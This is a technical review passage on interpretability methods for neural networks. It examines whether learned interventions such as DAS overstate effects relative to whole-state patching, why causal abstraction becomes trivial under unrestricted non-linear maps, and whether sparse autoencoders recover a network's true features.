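The training objective determines where DAS ends up within the range that the network allows. Arora and colleagues trained it with cross-entropy, which is lower when the patched network gives the source's answer a higher probability. Mueller and colleagues still used this objective for MIB in 2025. Suppose the network gives the right answer a probability of 96% on the source input. A patch that reproduces this probability exactly has a loss of 0.041, while one that raises it to 99.9% has a loss of 0.001. Gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the loss after the patch has matched the network's own behaviour. Tigges and colleagues trained on the logit difference itself, which has no natural stopping point.

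Bao and colleagues argued in 2026 that maximising a probability makes interventions prone to overfitting, and proposed a variant of DAS called CDAS. CDAS patches activations in the same way but trains the patched network to match the source run's full set of next-token probabilities. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, so it increases when a patch makes the right answer more likely than it was in the source run.

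Tanyel and Ayvaz compared these objectives in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They also tried a squared error that penalises any difference between the effect of the patch and what they call the *total effect*, which is the effect of replacing the entire input. They began with the output of the last block at the last word. Everything that affects the prediction passes through this state, so patching the whole state produces exactly the total effect. They started each objective from the same random directions and measured the results on separate test pairs.

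With cross-entropy, DAS significantly exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect across models. With squared error, the DAS effect was typically within 3% of the total effect, and the medians for CDAS ranged from 0.91 to 1.06 times the total effect. Only the objective differed between these runs, so this is strong evidence that the objective causes most of the excess at this site.

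The angle also predicted how large an effect was possible. Most tasks contrast the same two answers every time, and in these the angle between the average change in the activation and the direction that determines the answer had a median of 79.7 degrees. That corresponds to a maximum of about 3.3 times the total effect. Angles measured on the training pairs predicted the actual maximum to within a median of 2.1–5.6%, depending on the model. (These figures leave out Gemma-2-9B, which limits the size of its final logits and fits the first-order theory less well.)

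Tanyel and Ayvaz also looked for a second variable that might be opposing the effect. CausalGym's agreement tasks often change the noun as well as its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". When the researchers changed only the number, DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases, by about as much as before.

Memorising the training sentences doesn't explain the excess either, because the excess persisted on new indirect-object templates. It often disappeared on test sentences with a different grammatical construction, but mostly because no single direction could exceed the total effect on those sentences.

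The exceptions also support the explanation. In 28 cases, some direction could exceed the total effect, but cross-entropy DAS did not find one. In all but one of these, the base's expected answer was "ever", to which the models gave a probability below 1%. Lowering that probability further would have increased the logit difference considerably but hardly changed the cross-entropy.

### Effects at sites where the whole state does nothing

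Deeper inside the network, the effect of whole-state patching is no longer known in advance, because the activation at one word usually carries only part of what determines the answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this effect at 18,221 sites in six models with up to about a billion parameters. DAS trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 sites, or about 90%. The median excess at those 16,489 sites was 14% of the total effect.

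Patching the whole state at one word might understate that word's importance if the network needs other words to change as well. So the researchers also patched each site together with one other part of the sentence and measured how much the site added. They called the larger of the two results the effect in the site's "best context". DAS still had a significantly larger effect at 15,998 sites. At 4,300 of these, DAS had a detectable positive effect but the whole-state patch did not, even in its best context. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect, though one in ten was above 43%.

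For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B should complete the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is" with "great", and the patch is meant to make it answer "terrible" instead. At the verb "cherished" in layer 10, copying the whole activation from a negative review produced 9% of the total effect, while patching only the DAS direction produced 86%.

Much of this excess comes from changes in attention. An attention head calculates a score for each word, and the scores determine how much information it takes from each one. A DAS direction can combine the difference between the two reviews with a change that raises the verb's score, even if the whole-state patch would hardly change that score. Because attention weights depend exponentially on scores, a word that receives 1% of a head's attention would receive half of it if its score rose by 4.6. The last word can then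 take in far more information from the verb than it normally would.

To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches with every later attention pattern frozen at its value from the base run. The effect of DAS at the verb fell from 86% to 9% of the total effect. Across all 18,221 sites, freezing attention removed 58% of the summed excess but only 10% of the summed effect of whole-state patching. At the 4,300 sites where whole-state patching had no detectable effect, it removed 75% of the effect of DAS. Freezing attention did not remove the excess at the last word of the review, where the network produces its answer, so attention can't be the only cause.

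CDAS is less helpful at these inner sites than at the final state. It trains the patch to reproduce the source run's predictions, even where copying the site's entire activation would barely change the output. Of the 4,630 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, CDAS still produced an effect at 3,720, and cross-entropy did at 4,300. Aiming the squared error at the total effect had the same problem, but aiming it at the site's own whole-state effect brought DAS close to that value. This is largely expected when training towards a target, but it makes the size of a learned effect a poor measure of what the network does at a site.

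Directions that weren't trained by intervention can also change the output more than the whole state does. Outside the indirect-object tasks, the difference between the average activations for two answers produced 88% of the summed whole-state effect, and the average gradient produced 93%. The direction halfway between these two produced 211%, and training matters because it finds directions like that one.

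### Do the published results hold up?

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that CausalGym's released code had swapped the positions of the base and source tokens, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. They corrected the code and reran those tasks on five of the smaller models. The probes and the differences of averages rose to 96–100% of the effect of whole-state patching, while DAS remained at 1.9 to 3.7 times that effect. Since the probes nearly reproduce the effect of the whole activation, the fact that they score lower than DAS is no reason to think they are worse at finding what the network uses.

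Arora and colleagues had already suspected that DAS benefited from being trained on the model's outputs. They ran a control in which the correct answers were the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", and subtracted the control score from the original. In Pythia-1B, the resulting scores were 3.34 for DAS and 4.24 for the probe. The control shows that DAS can produce arbitrary answers, but it doesn't identify which sites in the network account for the excess.

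In a sentence such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the word "No" makes "any" a suitable continuation. Arora and colleagues traced this grammatical signal through Pythia-1B from "that" to "has" and then to the main verb. Whole-state patching mostly supports their account, showing the same path. But from layer 6, DAS interventions at the opening word also produced 1.1 to 1.4 times the total effect, while whole-state patching there produced at most 6% of it. Freezing attention removed at least 97% of the extra effect from DAS.

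The sentiment score of 109.8% may not be a real excess. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment from three random starts, the average was 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. The experiment used fewer than 30 test prompts per model, so its results are too uncertain to show that the direction changes the output more than the whole state does.

An excess may not show up in interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) at all. In 317 of the 1,103 cases where DAS exceeded the total effect at the final state, both DAS and whole-state patching got every test pair right. But higher accuracy than whole-state patching isn't always suspicious. RAVEL, for example, is designed so that copying the entire activation fails.

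### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend comparing every learned effect with whole-state patching at the same site:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching in its best context, with a confidence interval.
2. Divide the learned effect by this value. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the direction that training selected, and do not treat it as stronger evidence about the site.
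3. If the learned patch has an effect but whole-state patching has no clear positive effect, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend measuring the learned effect with attention frozen. The check needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no further training. The table shows the results for the film review, with each effect given as a multiple of the total effect.

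| Site | DAS | Whole state, best context | Ratio | DAS, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Last word, final state | 2.98 | 1.00 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

At "sweet" in layer 8, the DAS effect is about as large as the effect of the whole state. The DAS effect at "cherished" is larger, but it is weaker evidence about its site because nearly all of it is in excess of what the whole state can produce. A ratio of DAS effect to whole-state effect below one, as at "sweet" in layer 2, doesn't count against a direction, since the whole state may also carry other useful information.

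The theory works less well inside the network than at the final state. At 4,894 sites, at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly by changing attention. The experiments at inner sites patched only one direction at a time, and none of the fourteen models had been trained to follow instructions. The best context includes only one other part of the sentence, so it can miss an effect that requires three parts to change together. The additive formula doesn't apply to SAE entries because their directions overlap, but researchers can still compare the entries' effects with those of the whole state.

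Whole-state patching measures only the net effect of a site. If two real variables there cancelled each other out, it would show no effect, just as it would if the site were idle. Tanyel and Ayvaz accept that their comparison can't determine whether an effect that appears only under a learned patch is an illusion or evidence of hidden structure.

The ratio also cannot identify the right direction. In the three-unit network, the disputed diagonal has a ratio of 1, the same as unit 3. Makelov and colleagues had independent evidence for the residual-stream direction in GPT-2, which has a ratio of 1.14. Judged by effect size alone, the disputed direction would look better than the well-supported one.

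## Is it enough that a network matches an algorithm under intervention?

A patch along one direction tests one prediction. A much stricter standard requires every change to an algorithm's variables to have a counterpart in the network with the same result. When this holds, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. This standard rules out many accounts that would pass a single patching test. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that it rules out very little unless researchers also limit how they translate between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables.

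### An algorithm with two variables

The usual example is hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists have used to study abstract reasoning in children and animals. Each input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm works out whether each pair matches and then compares the results:

$$B_1 = (x_1 = x_2), \qquad B_2 = (x_3 = x_4), \qquad \text{answer} = (B_1 = B_2).$$

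Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a small network by hand to follow this algorithm. A simplified version, for objects coded as 0 or 1, has four hidden units:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), & u_2 &= \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1),\\
u_3 &= \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), & u_4 &= \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3).
\end{aligned}
$$

The network then computes $y = |u_1 + u_2 - u_3 - u_4|$ and answers "true" if $y$ is zero. The first two units correspond to $B_1$, which is true when they are equal, and the last two correspond to $B_2$ in the same way.

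Let the source be (1, 0, 1, 1), whose first two entries differ. The table shows what happens when we insert its value of $B_1$ into two different bases.

| Base | Algorithm's answer, before and after | Hidden units after patching $u_1$ and $u_2$ | Network's answer | Answer after whole-state patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | true, then false | (1, 0, 0, 0) | false | false |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | false, then true | (1, 0, 0, 1) | true | false |

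The same swap has opposite effects in the two rows, and the network's output matches the algorithm's both times. Whole-state patching gives the source's answer in both rows, so it doesn't match the algorithm in the second. A complete match requires the outputs to agree for every base and source, whether the patch changes $B_1$, $B_2$, or both at once with values from two different sources. With 16 possible inputs, that makes 256 patches for each variable and 4,096 for the two together.

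### The formal definition

Both the network and the algorithm are *causal models*: a set of variables and, for each one, a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. An intervention overrides a mechanism, for example by holding a variable at a fixed value. Call the network $L$ and the algorithm $H$. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a second map $\omega$ translates interventions. The central condition is

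$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

In the strictest version, *constructive abstraction*, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons. The groups can't overlap, but some neurons may belong to no group. The hand-built network meets this condition, but trained networks tend to spread each variable over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues could not find suitable groups in a network trained on hierarchical equality until they rotated its hidden layer.

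That preliminary step is the *alignment map* $\phi$. It can be any function that has an inverse, and the patch becomes

$$h_{\text{patched}} = \phi^{-1}\bigl(\phi(h_{\text{base}}) \text{ with the variable's coordinates from } \phi(h_{\text{source}})\bigr).$$

DAS is the case where $\phi$ is a rotation. A language model has too many possible pairs of inputs to test them all, so researchers test a sample. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how a Llama model adds, defines causal abstraction relative to a dataset of input pairs, so a complete match means an IIA of 100% on that dataset.

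### Any algorithm for the task

Nothing in the definition requires $\phi$ to be linear. Sutter and colleagues ask what happens if it can be any invertible function, and make five assumptions:

1. Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it without a tie.
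4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a separate position for each variable, in the right order, and at least one position to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, whatever intermediate steps the algorithm takes. This holds at least for patches whose values come from real inputs.

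The second and third assumptions are the strongest. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds with probability one for transformers with random weights and unlimited numerical precision. The third can fail in a language model with a large vocabulary, although nearly every token seems to be reachable in practice.

### How the map does the algorithm's work

The proof builds a map that acts as a lookup table. By the first two assumptions, each input can have a number and its own activation. Suppose a layer has two positions, one for the algorithm's variable and one to spare. The map recodes the activation for input $i$ as

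$$\phi(h_i) = (i, i),$$

so that either position alone identifies the input. (The real proof uses any code with this property.) Now patch the variable from input 42 into input 17. The result is (42, 17), a code that no ordinary input has, because its two positions disagree.

The map's inverse must still send this code to some activation, and nothing so far determines which one. The code identifies both the base and the source, which is enough to compute the algorithm's output. The inverse can therefore send (42, 17) to any unused activation that makes the network produce that output.

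An unused activation that gives the required answer is always available. The third assumption guarantees at least one activation for each answer, and because the network is continuous, all activations close enough to it give the same answer. That region contains uncountably many points, but only countably many swaps are possible, so they can't use it up. Repeating the construction layer by layer, with the spare position preserving the information that later layers need, gives an IIA of 100%.

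In this construction, the network only has to distinguish inputs and be able to produce each answer. The comparison of $B_1$ with $B_2$ is built into the choice of $\phi^{-1}$. A researcher who preferred a rival algorithm could keep the same network and codes and change only where $\phi^{-1}$ sends the mixed codes. A perfect match therefore can't certify either algorithm.

A rotation has much less freedom. Once it is chosen, the patched state for every base-source pair is $h_{\text{base}} + P(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$, so it can't map each mixed code separately to a convenient activation.

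### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues used three kinds of map to test how hard such a map is to learn, which the theorem does not address. For the simplest, they left the neurons as they were and searched for the best ones to swap. The second is linear, as in DAS. The third is a reversible neural network, which repeatedly splits an activation in two and adds a function of one half to the other. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order recovers the original activation. More layers allow a more complicated map.

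They first trained a small network, with three hidden layers of 16 units, on hierarchical equality until it got over 99% of inputs right. For the algorithm that tests both equalities, non-linear maps scored close to 100% at every layer, while linear maps did substantially worse at the third layer than at earlier ones. Where the variables appeared to be therefore depended on the kind of map. The linear results alone might suggest that the network has stopped keeping the results of the two equality tests separate by the third layer.

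They then repeated the test on networks with random weights. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, although guessing would score about 50% and the network had learned nothing about equality.

The researchers also tested language models, using the indirect-object task with four Pythia models from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the second clause repeats the first name or the second, so changing it should switch the answer to the other name. Only the two larger models learn the task during training, yet non-linear maps reached 100% on untrained models of all four sizes.

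The theorem doesn't cover these untrained networks because it assumes that the network solves the task. The construction still suggests why the maps could succeed. Swapping between two different inputs creates a new code, and the map can send that code to an activation that produces the right name, regardless of what the network outputs for either sentence alone.

The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task only around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly before, during and after that point. A map with four layers mostly did as well but dipped at step 1,000, and maps with one or two layers reached a perfect match later in training. The match for linear maps roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

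The linear result is more informative because it changes when the network learns something. Sutter and colleagues say that it inclines them to think the model stores this variable linearly, but that they can't justify the inference formally. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these maps may have learned some of the task.

### Two networks with known algorithms

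A less familiar experiment in the same paper tests the maps on networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. The task is to evaluate a logical formula, where $p$, $q$ and $r$ each say whether a pair of objects matches:

$$(p \land q) \lor (q \land r) = q \land (p \lor r).$$

The two sides are always equal, but they suggest different algorithms. One computes "$p$ and $q$" and "$q$ and $r$", while the other computes "$q$" and "$p$ or $r$". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the first pair of variables in its second layer and another to store the second pair. They then tested both algorithms on both networks.

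| Variables the network was trained to store | Linear map, same algorithm | Linear map, rival algorithm | Non-linear map, rival algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$p$ and $q$", "$q$ and $r$" | about 100% | about 75% | almost 100% |
| "$q$", "$p$ or $r$" | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% |

The right algorithm had a clear advantage in both cases with linear maps, but almost none with non-linear maps. This is stronger evidence against unrestricted maps than the untrained networks provide, because these networks did implement an algorithm and the unrestricted maps failed to identify it. The result also supports linear maps, but only for two small networks trained to store the variables in separate neurons. A network trained without that constraint might store them in a way that is harder for linear maps to capture.

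### Where the flexible maps failed

Sutter and colleagues describe their theorem as a form of extreme overfitting. They prove that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

In the main language-model experiments, the test sentences were new but used the same names as the training sentences. When the researchers trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, they could no longer find a good map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the fully trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the network that could do the task from the one that couldn't, which testing on new sentences alone had not done.

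All three kinds of map also failed for one hierarchical equality algorithm, which stores the first object itself and works out the answer in a single later step. Its IIA stayed near 50%, even though the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist.

The activations still seemed to contain the information about the first object, since no two inputs in samples of 1.28 million gave the same activation. A non-linear map scored over 99% on its own training data when there were only 1,000 examples, but could not get above 55% when there were 1.28 million. The map was apparently too small to hold such a large lookup table.

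Training had also made the table harder to build. By the third layer, the closest activations with the same two equality values were about 45 times closer together than the closest ones with different values. In the raw inputs, the ratio was about two. To recover the exact first object, a map must separate activations that training has pushed together. A flexible map can therefore fail in practice, but the failure may reflect the map's size as much as the algorithm the network uses.

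### Does a rock compute?

The theorem revives an old argument in the philosophy of mind. Early accounts of computation held that a physical system implements a program if its states can be mapped to the program's states so that the transitions match. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) objected that this condition is far too easy to satisfy. A rock passes through a series of physical states as it warms in the sun. Someone could label those states with the successive states of a simple program, and the rock would count as running it.

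David Chalmers replied that the program's state must have several components, each realised by a part of the system, and that the parts must interact as the program requires. Both conditions must hold even for states that never occur. Causal abstraction makes such a requirement precise, since it covers the results of interventions as well as ordinary behaviour. Geiger and colleagues see the new theorem as a stronger version of the old objection because the mapping respects cause and effect and is still trivial.

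They accept the conclusion. On their definition, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted translations if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network in that class. If the class contains every invertible function, every network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They regard implementation as a useful minimal notion, because a researcher can use the translation to control the network in the algorithm's terms. They think the theorem undermines the idea that every implementation provides a good explanation.

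A circuit can implement an algorithm in an odd way. Suppose a circuit for hierarchical equality computes whether the first pair matches ($D_1$) and, separately, the final answer in one step from all four objects ($D_2$). No part of it records whether the second pair matches. But checking whether $D_1$ equals $D_2$ recovers that fact, so a one-to-one translation turns this circuit into the ordinary two-variable algorithm.

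The match requires a strange set of interventions. To make the algorithm's first variable true, the researcher has to hold $D_1$ at true and also replace the mechanism for $D_2$ with one that depends only on the second pair. Geiger and colleagues recognise the intuition that this circuit doesn't really use the two-variable algorithm, but they attribute that intuition to our ideas about good explanation.

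*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that, under the definition of causal abstraction, an algorithm that abstracts a network also abstracts any one-to-one recoding of that network, provided the interventions are recoded too. Causal abstraction can therefore support a claim about an algorithm without establishing which coordinates are the network's real parts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues found that reversible neural networks could learn the required interventions for untrained language models and for every algorithm except the one that stores the first object. Geiger and colleagues' statement that the interventions were strikingly difficult to find, and that even reversible networks could not learn them, applies only to that algorithm.

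### What representation requires

It is tempting to go from "the network implements this algorithm" to "these neurons represent whether the faces match". Geiger and colleagues discuss three conditions for such a claim:

- The state carries information about the property.
- The system uses that information to perform the task.
- The state can misrepresent the property.

The variable $B_2$ in the algorithm meets all three. It normally records whether the second pair matches, and the answer depends on it. If someone sets it to "different" when the two objects in that pair are the same, both $B_2$ and the answer are wrong.

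The third condition is harder for a real network to meet. Suppose a network follows the algorithm except on one pair of different faces, which it treats as the same. A more complicated algorithm that includes this exception would match the network perfectly, but under that algorithm the network's answer is correct. To say that the network misrepresents the faces, a researcher has to prefer the simpler algorithm despite its lower IIA, for instance because it predicts more or because the larger system treats the answer as an error.

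A perfect score is therefore not enough to establish what a network represents, and it is not always the right goal. Loose limits on the map between network and algorithm add to the problem because they let more algorithms fit the network, and each implies its own account of what the network represents.

Geiger and colleagues propose generalisation as the main test of whether an implementation explains anything. Suppose a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If she uses the two-variable algorithm, she should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up and down, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, whatever she was using represented sameness only within a narrower range. They also cite experiments by Huang and colleagues (2025), in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on altered versions of a task.

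By this test, the maps for untrained Pythia explain very little, because they stop working when the names change. The reply is a persuasive account of what researchers want from an explanation. But it shifts the burden of proof from finding a match to showing how well the match generalizes, and it leaves open how far the match must generalize.

### Are linear maps safe?

Restricting $\phi$ to linear functions blocks the lookup table, but it assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, but they cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. A linear map would miss such a variable, so a low linear score doesn't show that the variable is absent.

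A high linear score can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, and nothing later in the model reads it. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. The model should complete both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". *Parasite Features* shows how an alignment map could make it look as if the subject's gender determines the verb's number.

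Two coordinates are enough to see how. Let $g$ be the value of the added neuron, −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let $n$ control the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive ones for "are". Take the linear map

$$\phi(g, n) = (g,\; n - g), \qquad \phi^{-1}(a, b) = (a,\; a + b).$$

The sentence about the man has the state (−1, −1), which the map turns into (−1, 0). The sentence about the woman has the state (1, −1), which becomes (1, −2). Patching the first coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's gives (1, 0), which the inverse map turns into (1, 1). The verb is now "are", which neither sentence normally produces.

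Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. One direction distinguishes the inputs, another steers the output, and the map connects them. A parasite feature resembles the dormant route that Makelov and colleagues described, but its two directions concern different properties, and the steering direction is active on ordinary inputs, so a check for dormant directions might miss it.

The added neuron is artificial, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues also found parasite features in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Their definition requires the two directions to be causally independent in the model, which they admit is hard to define for a deep network. This matters because a genuine feature also connects a property of the input to a change in the output, but the model makes that connection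 itself. The score alone is not enough to determine whether it does.

### Non-linear maps in a public competition

The 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task was a public competition based on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered the part on locating variables, with two extensions of DAS. The first passes the rotated features through tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. The second also mixes the features with a small neural network.

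The table gives the IIA in percent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers. A dash means that the team submitted no result.

| Variable | DAS | With tanh | With neural network and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| City: continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| City: country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| City: language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Multiple choice: position | 77 | – | 81 |
| Multiple choice: letter | 94 | – | 95 |
| Addition: carried one | 54 | 53 | – |

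The gains on cities are large for that benchmark, where an unchanged model already scores about 50%. This could be because the model stores these attributes in a form that DAS handles badly, or because the new methods learned the attributes themselves. Arad and colleagues raise the second possibility, citing the theorem, and call for more controls before anyone concludes that the variables belong to the model.

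Some details count against a simple lookup table as the explanation. The more flexible method did no better than the simpler method on cities, and the simpler method did not improve on DAS for the carried 1. The final scores also came from private test data. Arad and colleagues note that the extra neural network operates only during training, so its benefit may come from how it changes the search for a good rotation. Running both methods on an untrained Llama would help separate these explanations, but the competition did not include this control.

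### Limiting or pricing the map

The dilemma in Sutter, Minder and colleagues' title is that a simple map may miss real variables, while a complex one may find variables that aren't there. Researchers faced much the same choice with probes, which can memorise a property instead of finding it in the activations. Sutter and colleagues list several responses from that debate, including measuring how a probe's accuracy rises with its complexity and penalising a probe for the length of its description, but note that none settled the matter.

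Their results suggest how researchers might penalize complex maps. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, maps with four or eight layers reached nearly perfect IIA even before training, while maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training advanced. A researcher could therefore report the simplest map that reaches a given IIA instead of the highest IIA that any map reaches. This would show a clear difference between the trained and untrained models. Researchers would still need a way to compare different kinds of map, and nobody has justified a particular way to weigh complexity against accuracy.

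*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids learning a map. It keeps some of the network's activations, replaces the mechanisms around them with simpler ones, and checks the reduced model with interchange interventions. The translation only reads off the remaining activations, so it can't perform the algorithm's computation. This rules out the lookup table, but the reduced model's variables have to be retained activations, so a variable spread over many neurons won't appear as a single variable.

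*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three safeguards against contrived maps: the variables should correspond to separate groups of low-level parts, the test should penalise maps that ignore real causal influences, and researchers should intervene on several variables at once, since changing one at a time can miss interactions. The paper concludes that these measures reduce the risk of a contrived map but don't eliminate it, and that a consistency score doesn't determine which of the valid abstractions is a good explanation. The lookup-table proof also shows that the third safeguard is not enough, because its map gives the right answer even when several variables change together.

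## Does sparsity single out the parts a network uses?

A patch along a plane gives the same result whichever pair of axes a researcher uses to describe the plane. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add a requirement that could settle the choice, which is that each activation should need only a few active parts. Suppose a network's activations in some plane are (2, 0), (5, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 4). Each point has one non-zero coordinate along the original axes. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, every point needs two, and (2, 0), for example, becomes (1.41, −1.41). Allowing only one active part per point therefore determines the axes, apart from their order, scale and sign. If the activations were spread evenly over the plane, almost every point would need two coordinates along any axes, and sparsity would not favour any of them.

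Sparsity matters even more when a dictionary has more entries than the activation has dimensions, because without a limit on the number of active entries, every activation would have infinitely many exact decompositions. Researchers use such dictionaries because they suspect that networks store more features than they have dimensions, along overlapping directions (the *superposition* hypothesis).

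### When are sparse parts unique?

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that sparse data can have only one sparse explanation. They write each data point as $y = Aa$, where the $m$ columns of $A$ are the true parts and $a$ lists how much of each part is present. Their theorem needs four conditions:

1. Every data point is an exact sum of at most $k$ parts.
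2. No two different combinations of at most $k$ parts give the same data point (the *spark condition*).
3. The data include enough examples of every possible set of $k$ parts. With random coefficients, $k + 1$ examples of each set are enough.
4. The learned dictionary also has $m$ entries, and it reconstructs every data point exactly with at most $k$ of them.

Any method that meets these conditions recovers the true parts, except for their order and scale. For example, when $k = 1$, each point contains one part. Points that share a part lie on a line, so a dictionary that uses one entry per point must have an entry along that line. When $k = 2$, the points made from parts 1 and 2 fill one plane, and the points made from parts 1 and 3 fill another. These planes meet along the direction of part 1, and the directions of the other parts can be found the same way.

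None of these conditions is guaranteed to hold for language models. Nobody knows $m$ or $k$ for a real network, and SAEs never reconstruct its activations exactly. The third condition also requires an enormous amount of data. With 3,200 parts and 20 active at a time, $k + 1$ examples of every set would come to about $10^{53}$ data points. That number is sufficient rather than necessary, so SAEs may well succeed with far less data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

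The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that a sparse dictionary assumes each feature is a single direction, and that an SAE can still return a reconstruction when the real features violate its assumptions. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the conditions for recovery hold.

Theoretical results on SAEs in particular are mixed. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified SAE and finds that it generally fails to recover the true features unless they are so sparse that two almost never occur together. In one example, three features have the values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the network has only two dimensions and stores the second and third features in opposite directions. These partly cancel (1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2), so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the weakest feature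 look like the strongest. The example breaks the spark condition, and no method could recover the true values from this activation alone, because the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce it too.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports more encouraging results for a training method that adjusts each dictionary entry's threshold according to how often the entry fires, with different target frequencies for different groups of entries. The paper proves that the method recovers the true features under a statistical model of the data. On real activations, the method found more consistent features across random starts than TopK, a common design that keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each activation.

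### Can SAEs find 3,200 known features?

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover known features from artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the true features, and built each activation by adding together about 20 of them with varying strengths. They gave each SAE the correct settings, with 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active at a time. They counted a true feature as recovered if some entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

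When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, with its looser batch-wide limit, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features while explaining about 67% of the variance. JumpReLU did about as badly, as did Matryoshka, which also trains smaller portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own.

A dictionary can come close to an explained variance of 67% without learning anything. If we draw 3,200 fresh random directions in 100 dimensions, pick the 20 most closely aligned with a given activation, and add them up with a suitable weight, the sum accounts on average for a little over 60% of the activation's squared length. A limit of 20 active entries out of 3,200 is loose enough that many wrong dictionaries can reconstruct activations fairly well within it.

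Korznikov and colleagues then made the frequencies more realistic, so that the most common features appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, so explained variance didn't distinguish TopK from the others.

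They suggest that TopK did better because its hard limit allows fewer alternative solutions, which fits the uniqueness theorem. But they also call its advantage an artefact of the simplified data, because frozen random dictionaries remained competitive with trained TopK SAEs on a real language model's activations. That conclusion seems too strong, because they argue that the benchmarks can't show whether an SAE has found the true features. Similar results on those benchmarks therefore can't show that TopK has lost its advantage.

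The features in this experiment also occur independently, whereas real concepts tend to occur together. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and a hierarchy in which a specific feature can appear only if its more general parent does. No design recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs found the best features despite reconstructing poorly, while a design that picks its entries one at a time reconstructed well by exploiting the overlap between features. Matryoshka SAEs succeeded here but failed in the simpler test, which suggests that the best design depends on the structure of the data, and researchers don't know that structure for a language model.

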